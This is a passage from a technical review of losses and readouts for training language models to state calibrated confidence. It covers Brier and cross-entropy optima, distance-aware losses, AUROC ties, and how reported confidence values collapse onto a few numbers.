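In the same study, adding distance to the loss made the results of supervised fine-tuning worse. When Zhang and colleagues replaced cross-entropy with a regression loss on the confidence score, the Brier score rose from 0.091 to 0.129, the calibration error rose from 0.152 to 0.198, and the rank correlation between confidence and factual accuracy fell from 0.51 to 0.47. They suspect that the regression loss trains the model to imitate absolute scores at the expense of judging the current sentence, but they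 did not test this.

### Binary labels and fractional targets

If the training signal is whether the answer was correct, the target is always the top or bottom of the confidence scale. For a wrong answer, the squared penalty rises from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top, and for a correct answer it falls from 1 to 0. Each answer can push the confidence in only one direction because no level lies beyond the target.

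Senoglu and colleagues illustrate the order with a scale on which the correct value is 2, so that predicting 3 costs less than predicting 7. They use this example to describe ConfTuner, the method of Li and colleagues, but ConfTuner's labels are binary and none of its training answers has a target of 2. On a ten-point scale, 3 costs 0.09 and 7 costs 0.49 if the answer is wrong. If the answer is correct, the costs are the other way round. The preference for 3 appears only in the average over many answers. Suppose that one in five answers of a certain kind is correct. The average penalty of level $v$ is then $(v-0.2)^2 + 0.16$:

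| Level | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty if the answer is wrong | 0 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 1 |
| Penalty if the answer is correct | 1 | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0 |
| Average penalty | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.41 | 0.80 |

The weighted average of the first two rows has its minimum at 0.2, although neither row does on its own. Cross-entropy with the same binary labels does not have this effect. Its targets are always level 0 or level 1, so the best distribution puts 0.8 on level 0 and 0.2 on level 1. This is equivalent to the two-token readout, where the expected confidence is correct but the written number is always 0 or 1.

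A fractional target lies between 0 and 1, so the squared penalty for a single answer grows as the stated confidence moves away from the target in either direction. With a target of 0.4, the penalty is 0.04 at both 0.2 and 0.6, and 0.16 at both 0 and 0.8. Senoglu and colleagues get their fractions from repeated answers to a question. Zhang and colleagues have a language model rate the accuracy of each sentence from 0 to 10.

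Wang and colleagues use the same blended target as DCPO, weight its parts equally, and measure the success rate over 50 responses. But 61% of their targets were still exactly 0 or 1, because the model solved many questions either every time or never. So they drew equal numbers of training responses for each target value.

They then trained on these targets with plain cross-entropy, before any reinforcement learning. On mathematical benchmarks, the ECE of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model fell from 0.34 to 0.14 and its AUROC rose from 0.72 to 0.80. On general reasoning questions, which were unlike the training data, the ECE fell from 0.47 to 0.25 but the AUROC dropped from 0.66 to 0.61. A loss that doesn't account for the distance between confidence levels can therefore improve calibration substantially, plausibly because the data already reflect their order. Questions of similar difficulty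 have similar targets, and cross-entropy fits the spread of those targets. Whether a distance-aware loss would have done better with the same targets is unknown.

### Other losses that take distance into account

Researchers have proposed several ways to make a token loss depend on distance from the target, mostly for numbers other than confidence. The table applies them to the two models from the start of this section, which both assign probability 0.6 to the target $t = 0.2$. $K$ is the number of levels, here 11, and $F_k$ is the total probability of the levels up to and including $v_k$.

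| Loss | Formula | Other 0.4 on 0.3 | Other 0.4 on 0.7 | Outputs it has been used to train |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | $-\log q_t$ | 0.51 | 0.51 | Stated confidence, among many others |
| Expected-score loss | $\sum_i q_i(v_i-t)^2$ | 0.004 | 0.100 | Stated confidence |
| Score of the mean | $(\bar c-t)^2$ | 0.0016 | 0.040 | Arithmetic, judges' scores; confidence with two tokens |
| Smoothed targets | $-\sum_i \tilde y_i\log q_i$ | 2.13 | 2.96 | Numbers in text |
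| Earth mover's distance | $\sum_i q_i\lvert v_i-t\rvert$ | 0.04 | 0.20 | Arithmetic, household forecasts |
| Ranked probability score | $\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K-1}\bigl(F_k-\mathbb{1}[t\le v_k]\bigr)^2$ | 0.016 | 0.080 | Rubric grades, synthetic numbers |

Smoothed targets keep cross-entropy and change the label. Instead of putting all the target probability on one level, the trainer spreads it over the neighbours with a bell curve:

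$$\tilde y_i \propto \exp\!\left(-\frac{(v_i-t)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

With $\sigma = 0.1$, the target distribution has about 0.40 on the level 0.2, 0.24 on each neighbour and 0.05 on each level two steps away. For this row of the table, the nine remaining levels have a probability of 0.01 each, taken from the misplaced 0.4, because the loss would otherwise be infinite. Zausinger and colleagues, who use this method as a baseline, object that the uncertainty in such a label is "entirely fabricated". Smoothing also biases confidence targets at the ends of the scale toward the middle. A target of 0 can only spread upwards, so its mean becomes about 0.05. With binary labels, every target is at one end of the scale and has this bias.

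*Nonparametric Probabilistic Regression with Coarse Learners* (2022) uses a related idea. It computes the cross-entropy several times, merging neighbouring values into one class in different ways, and averages the results. Its example weights are 0.2 for the separate levels and 0.4 for each of two ways of pairing neighbours. With these weights, the loss is 0.31 when the misplaced probability is on 0.3 and 0.51 when it is on 0.7. The loss already reaches the full 0.51 when the miss is two steps.

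The earth mover's distance is the Wasserstein distance with the plain distance in place of its square. It is the averaged version of the number token loss, which Zausinger and colleagues introduced and added to cross-entropy with a weight of 0.3. On mathematics questions of the kinds seen in training, it raised T5's accuracy from 0.64 to 0.75, while the squared version reached 0.72. *HouseholdBench* (2026) reports that a number token loss also improved predictions of probabilities in a benchmark of household economic behaviour. Predicting probabilities is closer to expressing confidence, but these probabilities describe households rather than how likely the model's own answer is to be correct.

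Anyone who applies this loss to confidence has to choose the scale of the levels carefully, because it affects how much more a far miss is penalized than a near one. If the levels run from 0 to 1, the combined loss is 0.52 for the near miss and 0.57 for the far one, because cross-entropy makes up most of both. If the same levels run from 0 to 10, the losses are 0.63 and 1.11.

Binary labels cause a more serious problem. When the target is an end of the scale, the earth mover's distance is $\lvert\bar c-y\rvert$, the absolute score, which is improper. The loss therefore trains the model to report an extreme, even though it respects the order of the levels. Fractional targets are nearly necessary with this loss.

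The ranked probability score avoids this by squaring differences between cumulative probabilities. Each term is a Brier score for the event that the target is at most $v_k$, so the true distribution of targets has the lowest expected score. On an evenly spaced scale from 0 to 1, the score is related to the earth mover's distance by

$$\text{RPS} = \sum_i q_i\lvert v_i-t\rvert - \frac12\sum_{i,j} q_i q_j\lvert v_i-v_j\rvert$$

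For the near miss, the ranked probability score is $0.04 - 0.024 = 0.016$. The second term offsets part of the penalty for a spread-out distribution, whereas the expected-score loss penalizes spread. With binary labels, the ranked probability score therefore has the same optimum as cross-entropy, with probability 0.8 on level 0 and 0.2 on level 1, and the number the model writes is again an extreme. The score would suit a system that uses the expected confidence, or one with fractional targets.

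*Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Measures for Ordinal Classification through Binary Reduction* (2025) warns that losses designed for ordered classes, including the squared earth mover's distance, give the wrong incentive for estimating probabilities. The warning fits the plain earth mover's distance but is harder to accept for the squared version, which in its usual form sums squared differences of cumulative probabilities and so equals the ranked probability score up to a constant factor.

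*RubriX* (2026) describes a model that grades text on an ordered rubric and was trained with cross-entropy plus the ranked probability score. The ranked probability score was so much smaller than the cross-entropy that the developers continually rescaled it to give both terms equal weight. *Evaluating Evidence Grounding Under User Pressure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models* (2026) uses the ranked probability score to evaluate the probabilities that models assign to four confidence labels, from "low" to "very high", but not to train the models.

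In *Training Autoregressive Language Models on Rounded, Bounded, and Censored Numerical Labels*, Yan, Miao and colleagues (2026) compared cross-entropy with the continuous ranked probability score, the version of the ranked probability score for finely spaced numbers. They fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 8,000 numbers drawn from known distributions. Training with cross-entropy gave a slightly better ranked probability score than training on the score directly (0.2165 against 0.2197, where lower is better). Training on the score was at a disadvantage because it used only two randomly chosen thresholds out of 9,999 for each example. Still, the result suggests that with enough exact labels, a model trained with cross-entropy can learn the order without a distance term.

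Yan and colleagues' method would also help with confidences such as 0.35, which take several tokens. A number token loss applied digit by digit penalizes an error of one equally in the tenths and hundredths places. Yan and colleagues instead multiply and add the digit probabilities to get the exact probability that the whole number is below a threshold, so the loss depends on distances between complete numbers.

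## Ranking answers by confidence: ties and what the distribution recovers

Distance-aware losses order the confidence levels for a single answer, but most uses of confidence depend on how different answers rank against each other. For example, a program that accepts confident answers and sends the rest to a human needs correct answers to rank above wrong ones. Written confidences often rank answers poorly because a model writes the same number after many different answers.

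### Ties and thresholds

Suppose a program accepts every answer whose confidence reaches some threshold. Raising the threshold rejects more wrong answers and usually more correct ones too. No threshold can separate two answers with the same confidence, so a model that writes only three different numbers leaves the program with three useful thresholds.

AUROC gives half credit for each tied pair, which is the average credit for ordering the pair at random. In the earlier example with ten answers, the correct answer had higher confidence in 16 of the 24 pairs, tied in 6 and had lower confidence in 2, so AUROC was 0.79. If further information broke the ties, AUROC could rise as high as 0.92 if all six were broken correctly, or fall as low as 0.67 if all six were broken incorrectly.

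The confidence distribution is one source of such information. In the running example, the model gives probabilities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 to the levels 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9. Take a second answer for which the probabilities are 0.02, 0.08 and 0.90. The greedy value is 0.9 for both. Suppose the first answer is wrong and the second is correct:

| Readout | First answer (wrong) | Second answer (correct) | Average credit for the pair |
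|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy value | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Sampled value | 0.2, 0.6 or 0.9 | 0.2, 0.6 or 0.9 | 0.65 |
| Expected confidence | 0.74 | 0.86 | 1 |

Sampling gives the correct answer higher confidence in 37% of runs and gives both answers the same confidence in 57%. The expected confidence differs between the two answers every time.

The expected confidence gets full credit here only because the model spread its probability more widely on the wrong answer. If the first answer had been correct, the expected confidence would have gotten no credit, which is worse than a tie. It can also reverse the order of two answers that the written numbers had separated. An answer with probability 0.55 on the level 0.9 and 0.45 on the level 0.2 has a greedy value of 0.9 but an expected confidence of 0.585, so expected confidence ranks it below an answer with all its probability on 0.6. So whether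 the expected confidence ranks answers better has to be tested empirically.

AUROC scores from different papers may not be comparable, because not everyone gives half credit for ties. The formula that Wang, Ma and Liu print counts only strict wins, so a constant confidence scores 0 instead of 0.5, and the ten answers above score 0.67 instead of 0.79. Since an expected confidence almost never ties, switching to it looks like a bigger improvement under the strict formula than under the usual one.

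### How few values models use

In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) used greedy decoding and asked six models for a whole-number confidence from 0 to 100. The questions covered general knowledge, school mathematics and common misconceptions.

| Model | Most frequent value (share of reports) | Share of the three most frequent values | Distinct values used | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95 (42%) | 85% | 21 | 0.81 |
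| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 (68%) | 92% | 17 | 0.78 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90 (36%) | 78% | 28 | 0.76 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 90 (39%) | 82% | 24 | 0.72 |
| Qwen3-235B | 95 (51%) | 89% | 19 | 0.79 |
| Qwen3-30B | 100 (56%) | 90% | 15 | 0.68 |

This is collapse, and the models favour high values whether or not their answers are correct. GPT-5.2 was right on 85% of the answers it marked 95. Gemini was right on 79% of the answers it marked 100 and 78% of all its answers, so a user could learn almost nothing from a score of 100 about whether an answer was more likely than usual to be correct.

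That last figure is hard to reconcile with the AUROC of 0.79 that Dai and Wang report for Gemini. If 68% of the answers share the top value and 79% of those are correct, even a perfect ranking of all the other answers would give an AUROC of only about 0.57. The figures are averages over three datasets, which may explain part of the gap. The counts of values are simpler measurements and don't depend on the AUROC.

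The models also mostly report round numbers. Between 89% and 97% of the reports were multiples of five. When the prompt set the range to 0–73, at least 71% of each model's reports were still multiples of five. Sampling GPT-5.2 at a temperature of 1 made little difference, with multiples of five still making up 88% of its reports. Dai and Wang attribute this to how often such numbers occur in the models' pretraining text.

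A finer scale does not solve the problem. Dai and Wang measured metacognitive efficiency, which compares how well high confidence identifies a model's correct answers with how well the model does on the task. A value of 1 means that confidence identifies correct answers as well as the model's task performance allows. Every model scored higher on a 0–20 scale than on a 0–100 scale (0.95 against 0.92 for GPT-5.2, and 0.89 against 0.82 for Llama 4 Maverick), and lowest on a 0–5 scale. However, the measure splits reports into high and low confidence at a fixed cutoff of 0.9 or 0.95. Above 0.9 there is one level on the 0–5 scale, two on the 0–20 scale and ten on the 0–100 scale, so part of the difference may come from where the cutoff falls.

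Reported confidences collapse onto a few values just as much when models classify text. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé, 2026), Qwen3-32B judged whether 872 film reviews were positive or negative. It used only eight different confidence values, and more than half of its reports were exactly 95%. Across four datasets, its five most common values made up 92% of reports, compared with 96% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Letting the models reason first lowered both figures only to about 90%.

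The film reviews show what this costs a program that rejects uncertain answers. At one threshold it rejects 23.6% of the answers and is right on 97.9% of the rest. At the next it rejects 39.7% and is right on 98.7%. A user who requires 98% has to take the second option and loses a further 16% of the data. (The requirement of 98% is a convenient choice, since the first threshold misses it by a tenth of a point.)

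Fan and colleagues found that confidence can still collapse after training with calibration rewards, with correct and wrong answers sharing a few written values.

### Changing only the readout

If the distribution holds information that the written number loses, a better readout should help without further training. The oldest test is in an appendix to *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, by Lin, Hilton and Evans. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on addition and subtraction with cross-entropy, then read its confidence in two ways on other kinds of arithmetic. In one set, each question had several correct answers ("Name any prime number below 208"), and the other set used multiplication and division. The table gives the Brier score and a calibration error, both in percent. The calibration error resembles ECE but uses bins with equal numbers of answers.

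| Confidence format and readout | Several correct answers: Brier | Calibration error | Multiplication and division: Brier | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers, greedy | 22.0 | 16.4 | 15.5 | 19.0 |
| Numbers, expected | 21.5 | 14.6 | 15.0 | 18.9 |
| Words, greedy | 29.0 | 24.0 | 12.7 | 10.6 |
| Words, expected | 26.0 | 21.7 | 12.7 | 13.3 |

Most of the gains were small, and one calibration error rose from 10.6 to 13.3. The largest improvement in the Brier score, three points, came with the words, where greedy decoding allows only five values. An even split between the words for 50% and 70% gives an expected confidence of 60%, which no single word stands for. The words were first names such as "john" and "sam", used because they worked very slightly better than "low" and "high". The model can only have learned the names' values from the fine-tuning, and averaging over them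 still helped on one of the two sets. Lin, Hilton and Evans did not report AUROC for this comparison, so it is unclear whether the ranking improved.

Merdjanovska and colleagues did measure the ranking. They left Qwen3-32B untrained and asked for a percentage, which the model writes as a tens digit $x_1$ and a units digit $x_2$. In place of the written digits they took the expected value of each:

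$$\sum_{d=0}^{9} 10d\,P(x_1=d) + \sum_{d=0}^{9} d\,P(x_2=d)$$

They compared this with several other readouts, including the average of four confidences sampled at temperature 1. The results are averages over four datasets, which cover the sentiment of film reviews on two scales, the topics of questions and the relevance of products to a search. AUARC is the area under the accuracy-rejection curve, which shows accuracy on the remaining answers as a program rejects more of the least confident ones. Cost is relative to asking for the category alone.

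| Readout | AUROC | ECE | AUARC | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written confidence, greedy | 0.661 | 0.235 | 0.713 | 1.7 |
| Expected value of the digits | 0.670 | 0.234 | 0.736 | 1.7 |
| Average of four sampled confidences | 0.678 | 0.238 | 0.734 | 6.8 |
| Probability of the category's own token | 0.623 | 0.283 | 0.723 | 1.0 |

The expected value raised AUROC by 0.9 points and left calibration almost unchanged. It required no extra computation from the model, which already produces the digit probabilities. On the film reviews, a program that needed 98% accuracy could reach it by rejecting 28.1% of the answers instead of 39.7%.

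The larger gain in AUARC, 2.3 points, depends on how one treats ties. Eight confidence values give the curve only a few real points, so one has to choose how to fill the gaps between them. Merdjanovska and colleagues keep the accuracy constant up to the next threshold. Much earlier work joins the points with straight lines, which would give the greedy written confidence a score of 0.758, higher than the expected value's 0.736. The expected value has so few ties that the choice barely affects it. Straight lines overstate the score because they count thresholds that do not exist. Steps somewhat understate it, because a program could reject a random part of a tied group and reach an accuracy between the step and the line. AUROC with half credit already accounts for this random choice, so its gain of 0.9 points is the better estimate of what the digits contribute.

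This increase in AUROC is small given the extra resolution. The greedy readout produced 8 to 12 distinct values per dataset, whereas the expected value produced 630 to 2,227. If most of the new distinctions had separated correct answers from wrong ones, AUROC would have risen much further.

Fan and colleagues report larger AUROC gains from a similar swap on reasoning models, but they sampled their written values at a temperature of 0.7, so the swap removed sampling noise as well as ties. Merdjanovska and colleagues started from greedy values, which have no sampling noise.

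The order of the levels also matters. After a false sentence, Zhang and colleagues' fine-tuned model assigned the most probability to levels 0 and 10. An expected confidence near 5 would then be an average of opposite extremes instead of a report of moderate confidence. It might still correctly rank the sentence below a true one, but a small shift in probability between 0 and 10 would change it a lot.

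### Obtaining the expected confidence in practice

The formula for two digits is an approximation. The units digit depends on the tens digit, so an exact average needs the distribution of the units digit after every possible tens digit. Getting these distributions takes a separate run of the network for each tens digit, and an ordinary interface returns only the probabilities that follow the digit the model wrote. Merdjanovska and colleagues therefore treat the two digits as independent.

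Suppose a model would write 95 with probability 0.6 and 60 with probability 0.4. The exact expected confidence is

$$0.6 \times 95 + 0.4 \times 60 = 81$$

If the model writes 95, the interface shows the tens digits 9 and 6 with their probabilities, here 0.6 and 0.4, and a units digit of 5. The approximation gives $10 \times (0.6 \times 9 + 0.4 \times 6) + 5 = 83$. The error is at most nine points times the probability of the other tens digits, and it is usually much smaller. Merdjanovska and colleagues consider this acceptable because the tens digit dominates the total. That seems right for calibration but is less clear for ranking, because many of the hundreds of new values differ by a fraction of a point, and an error of two points can change their order.

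The formula also assumes that every number has two digits and that each digit is one token. Without a separate rule, it would treat 100 as 10, and Gemini wrote 100 after most of its answers. With tokenizers that encode a number such as 95 as a single token, the average is exact, but the program has to collect the probabilities of up to 101 tokens.

A scale from 0 to 9 avoids both problems, since each level is one digit and all the levels share one softmax. It also appears to rank answers about as well as percentages do. When Merdjanovska and colleagues asked for a confidence from 0 to 9, the AUARC of the greedy written value was 0.716, against 0.713 for percentages, even though nearly all reports fell on five values. They tested this scale only with written confidences, not with the expected value.

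Access to probabilities is the harder limit to work around. Some interfaces return probabilities for only the few most likely tokens. Lin, Hilton and Evans summed over the top five when they gave GPT-3 examples in the prompt instead of fine-tuning it. In the running example, a program given only the top two levels would compute an expected value of 0.72, or 0.80 with renormalizing, instead of the correct 0.74. Other interfaces return no probabilities, so Merdjanovska and colleagues have no expected value for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

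Repeated sampling can replace the full distribution, because the average of many sampled confidences approaches the expected confidence. Averaging four samples raised Claude's AUROC from 0.691 to 0.705, but this takes about four times as much computation as asking once. Each sample also contains a new answer, so the average partly reflects confidence in answers other than the one being scored.

A person who reads the model's text sees only the written confidence, such as "95%". They see the expected confidence only if the application computes it and displays it separately, and the two numbers may differ.

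### When training and use differ

Training that scores the mean of a model's confidence distribution can improve that mean without improving the confidence the model writes. A distribution with all its probability on 0.7 gets the same score as one with probability 0.3 on 0 and 0.7 on 1, because both have a mean of 0.7. Greedy decoding outputs 0.7 from the first distribution and 1 from the second. A model that splits its probability between 0 and 1 could therefore rank its answers perfectly by expected confidence and still write 1 after every answer that is more likely right than wrong.

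The loss is easy to compute in an idealized case. Suppose that the true probabilities of being correct are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that a two-token readout reproduces each of them exactly. Ranking by the readout gives an AUROC of 5/6, or about 0.83. Under greedy decoding the model writes "high" above one half and "low" below it. A correct answer then has a 75% chance of "high" and a wrong answer a 25% chance, which gives an AUROC of

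$$0.75 \times 0.75 + \tfrac12\,(0.75 \times 0.25 + 0.25 \times 0.75) = 0.75$$

A user of the written token therefore gets eight points less than the evaluation of the readout promised.

The opposite mismatch, training on written values and then reading the expected confidence, is milder, since any information left in the spread of the distribution is extra. However, sampled-value rewards with a squared penalty and the expected-score loss both penalize spread. As training concentrates the probability on one level, the expected confidence approaches the written number and adds less information.

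### Training the order directly

Written numbers can rank answers well. In the idealized case above, rounding every probability to one of ten evenly spaced levels lowers AUROC only from 0.833 to 0.830. Ties seriously harm the ranking when a model uses only two or three of the available levels. So another way to improve the ranking is to keep the written number and train the model to write higher numbers for better answers.

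Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *ORCE*, do this in two stages. The model first produces an answer, then estimates its confidence with the question and answer held fixed, so that training the confidence does not directly change how the model answers. They estimate how likely each answer is to be correct by sampling several completions from the model. They then use reinforcement learning to reward the model for giving higher written confidences to responses that are more likely to be correct. They report better calibration and better detection of wrong answers on reasoning and knowledge questions, with accuracy largely preserved.

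*Ranking-Aware Calibration for Reliable Multimodal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an explicit formula for a penalty of this kind. For a better response $i$ and a worse response $j$ to the same question, with written confidences $c_i$ and $c_j$, it is

$$\ell_{ij} = \max\bigl(0,\ m - (c_i - c_j)\bigr)$$

where $m$ is a margin. With a margin of 0.1, two responses that both have a confidence of 0.9 incur a penalty of 0.1. The penalty disappears once the better response is at least 0.1 ahead. A tie therefore costs something even when both confidences are reasonable, which is not true of a Brier penalty on each response separately.

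Comparing responses to the same question holds difficulty constant, but AUROC over a test set also compares answers to different questions. Suppose a model gives confidence 0.5 to a correct answer and 0.4 to a wrong one on one question, and 0.9 and 0.8 on another. Both pairs are in the right order and meet the margin, but the wrong answer at 0.8 outranks the correct answer at 0.5, so the AUROC is 0.75. If the responses to a question are all correct or all wrong, there may be no pair to compare and therefore no penalty.

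*Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) aims at the overall ranking instead. Its reward is based on the error rate among accepted answers as a program lowers its confidence threshold, again using written confidences. This is difficult because an answer's place in the ranking depends on all the other answers, while each training step uses only a small batch. The paper also notes that a reward based on rank alone can leave the gap between correct and wrong answers arbitrarily small, and such a ranking may not carry over to new questions.

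An objective that depends only on the order of the confidences does not determine their values either, so calibration needs a term that compares confidence with outcomes or a correction after training. The pairwise penalty could use expected confidences instead of written ones, which would give it an exact gradient wherever it is above zero. But the trained model would again depend on a readout of the output distribution, which its users may not have.

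## What each objective makes the model report

Every objective has an optimum, the confidence distribution with the best average score, and the optimum tells us what a perfectly trained model would report. Suppose that a model has just given an answer and that, given everything the model can see at that point, the answer has a true chance $\eta = 0.7$ of being correct. The levels are 0, 0.1, ..., 1. The answer itself is fixed, so only the confidence can change. (Whether training actually reaches the optimum is a separate matter.)

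### The expected-score loss leads to a single level

The usual definition of a proper scoring rule requires the model to report the true probability, which is impossible if that probability isn't one of the levels. Li and colleagues therefore call a loss a proper scoring rule for verbalized confidence if its average is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the level closest to $\eta$. They prove in three steps that the tokenized Brier score has this property.

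1. Work out the average cost of a single level. If the model always wrote $v_i$, its average penalty would be the expected squared score from earlier,

$$f_i = (v_i-\eta)^2 + \eta(1-\eta)$$

With $\eta = 0.7$, this is 0.21 for the level 0.7, 0.22 for 0.6 and 0.8, 0.25 for 0.5 and 0.9, and 0.30 for 1.

2. Average over the confidence distribution. The loss becomes $\sum_i q_i f_i$, which is linear in the probabilities. A weighted average can't be lower than its smallest term, so the model does best by putting all its probability on the cheapest level.

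3. Find the cheapest level. The cost $f_i$ is a parabola in $v_i$, symmetric around $\eta$, so the cheapest level is the one nearest to $\eta$.

The confidence distribution in the running example has an average loss of 0.262, and moving all its probability to 0.7 lowers this to 0.21. If the true chance were exactly 0.65, the levels 0.6 and 0.7 would have the same average loss, and any split of probability between them would be optimal. The definition doesn't cover this case because it assumes a single nearest level.

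The Brier penalty on a sampled value has the same average, and so the same optimum. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proves a more general result for rewards on written confidence. If the reward is a proper scoring rule that never falls with confidence for correct answers and never rises with it for wrong ones, the optimal level is the one just below or just above the true chance of being correct.

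Under the logarithmic score, the best level to report is not always the one nearest the true chance. If the levels are 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 and the true chance is 0.81, the nearest level is 0.9, but 0.7 has the better average score (0.518 against 0.523, where lower is better). This happens because the logarithmic score penalizes confident mistakes heavily, which moves the boundary between the two levels from 0.80 to about 0.814. The squared score is symmetric, so the nearest level is always best.

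### Why an honest spread doesn't pay

A model might spread its probability over confidence levels from 50% to 90% to express uncertainty about how likely an answer is to be right. The expected-score loss penalizes this spread, because every other level has a higher expected loss than 70%.

In *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022) study the general case of a learner that predicts a distribution over possible probabilities and is trained on an ordinary loss averaged over that distribution. They prove that if the ordinary loss is convex, as the Brier and logarithmic scores are, the best prediction always puts all its weight on a single probability, however little data the learner has.

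For example, the optimum puts all the probability on 0.7 whether a coin lands heads in seven of ten tosses or in 700 of 1,000. But someone who starts with no preference among the possible biases should be much less certain after ten tosses. Bayes' rule gives a standard deviation of 0.13 after ten tosses and 0.014 after 1,000.

Adding a bonus for spread can keep the learner from reporting a single point, but the spread it reports then reflects the trainer's choice of weight for the bonus at least as much as the learner's knowledge. Bengs and colleagues simulated this with a fair coin, measuring spread by an entropy that runs from 0 for a single point to 9.97 for a uniform distribution. Without the bonus, the entropy was 0 at every sample size from 10 to 100,000. With it, the entropy fell as the data grew, but it also depended on the weight. After 1,000 tosses, it was 4.9 with a weight of 0.1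 and 8.2 with a weight of 10. The follow-up *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2023) concludes that there seems to be no meaningful loss of this kind that gets a learner to report its epistemic uncertainty faithfully.

So after training with the expected-score loss, a narrow confidence distribution isn't evidence that the model is sure of its stated confidence. This hardly matters for deciding whether to accept one answer, because an even split between 0.5 and 0.9 and a firm belief in 0.7 both imply that the answer is right with probability 0.7. The spread would matter for judging whether a second look at the problem is likely to change the confidence much.

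### Optima that leave the written number wrong

The score of the mean averages $(\bar c - 0.7)^2 + 0.21$, so every distribution with an expected confidence of 0.7 is optimal. The eleven probabilities have ten degrees of freedom because they must sum to one, and the loss fixes only one of the ten. The two optimal distributions compared earlier had greedy values of 0.7 and 1. Another puts probability 0.6 on the level 0.5 and 0.4 on the level 1, so its greedy value is 0.5.

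The written number can therefore be too low or too high even when the loss is at its minimum. But the expected confidence can fall between levels. If the true chance is 0.73, the model can put probability 0.7 on the level 0.7 and 0.3 on the level 0.8, which makes the expected confidence exactly 0.73.

Cross-entropy with binary labels is less permissive because it has only one optimum, which again matches the share of each label. At that optimum, the model puts probability 0.7 on the level 1 and 0.3 on the level 0. The expected confidence of 0.7 has an average Brier score of 0.21. The greedy value is 1, with a Brier score of $0.3^2 + 0.21 = 0.30$. A sampled value does worse, with a score of $0.7 \times 0.3 + 0.3 \times 0.7 = 0.42$, which is the probability that the model writes 1 after a wrong answer or 0 after a correct one. Half of this score is unavoidable, and the other half is the variance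 of the confidence distribution.

The table collects the optima for the objectives defined earlier. The last three columns give the average Brier score under each readout.

| Objective | Optimal distribution at $\eta = 0.7$ | Expected confidence | Greedy value | Sampled value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected-score loss, or Brier penalty on a sampled value | All on 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Cross-entropy toward the level 0.7 | All on 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
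| Score of the mean | Any with mean 0.7 | 0.21 | Depends on the distribution | 0.21 to 0.42 |
| Cross-entropy with binary labels | 0.3 on 0 and 0.7 on 1 | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| Two-token readout, squared or log loss | 0.3 on "low" and 0.7 on "high" | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| Expected absolute difference, binary labels | All on 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Cross-entropy toward 0.7 looks as good as the expected-score loss here, but someone has to supply the 0.7, while training with the expected-score loss reaches it using only outcomes.

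### What a coarse scale costs

Rounding to a level has a price, and Wang and colleagues give a formula for it. If $d$ is the distance from the true chance to the nearest level that the model uses, its average Brier score can't be lower than $\eta(1-\eta) + d^2$, and always writing that nearest level achieves this. On a scale with $N$ equal steps from 0 to 1, no chance is more than half a step from a level, so

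$$\text{extra Brier score} \le \left(\frac{1}{2N}\right)^2 = \frac{1}{4N^2}$$

The limit is 0.0025 for eleven levels ($N = 10$) and 0.000025 for percentages ($N = 100$). If the true chances are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average added loss is a third of the limit. These amounts are far smaller than the unavoidable loss of 0.21.

Li and colleagues treat each digit $i$ from 0 to 9 as the value $i/9$, which makes the limit about 0.003. The value nearest to 0.7 is 6/9, or 0.667, so a perfectly trained model writes "6". Reading this as 60% gives an error of 0.1, three times the rounding error.

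By the same formula, if a model only ever writes 0.9 or 1, an answer with a true chance of 0.3 adds $0.6^2 = 0.36$ to the loss, 144 times the most that rounding to eleven levels can add. The number of levels the prompt offers matters much less than whether the model uses the low ones.

### One value per answer and one value for all answers

The expected-score loss is lowest when the model puts all the probability on one level for each answer. Different answers can have different levels, so this optimum doesn't imply collapse. Fan and colleagues prove that a sampled confidence either adds its variance to the loss or becomes deterministic after a given text. They also note that becoming deterministic doesn't by itself stop the model from writing other values after other texts.

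Suppose a model answers equal numbers of three kinds of question, on which its chances of being right are 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2. At the optimum, it writes the matching value for each kind, with no spread in any of the three confidence distributions. A collapsed model might write 0.6, its overall accuracy, every time.

| Reports on the three kinds of question | Spread within each distribution | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
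|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2 | None | 0 | 0.153 | 0.82 |
| 0.6 every time | None | 0 | 0.240 | 0.50 |

Both models are calibrated, and each puts all its probability on a single report for each question. The collapsed model's loss is higher by 0.087, the variance of the three true chances. The expected-score loss therefore penalizes collapse whenever the model can distinguish the questions. If it can't, 0.6 is the best report, and the collapse is due to the model's limited knowledge.

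Evidence from before confidence training also suggests that the loss isn't the original cause of high reported confidence. Wang and colleagues sampled ten responses per mathematics question from three models that had not yet had this training, and fewer than 5% of the reported confidences were below 0.5. Training with a calibration reward therefore starts with models that rarely report low confidence, and it may fail to change that.

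At the optimum of the expected-score loss, each distribution concentrates on a single value, so the expected confidence adds no information to the written number. For example, two answers with true chances of 0.68 and 0.72 both get exactly 0.7. Training with the score of the mean could still give them different expected confidences.

### Binary, fractional and mixed targets

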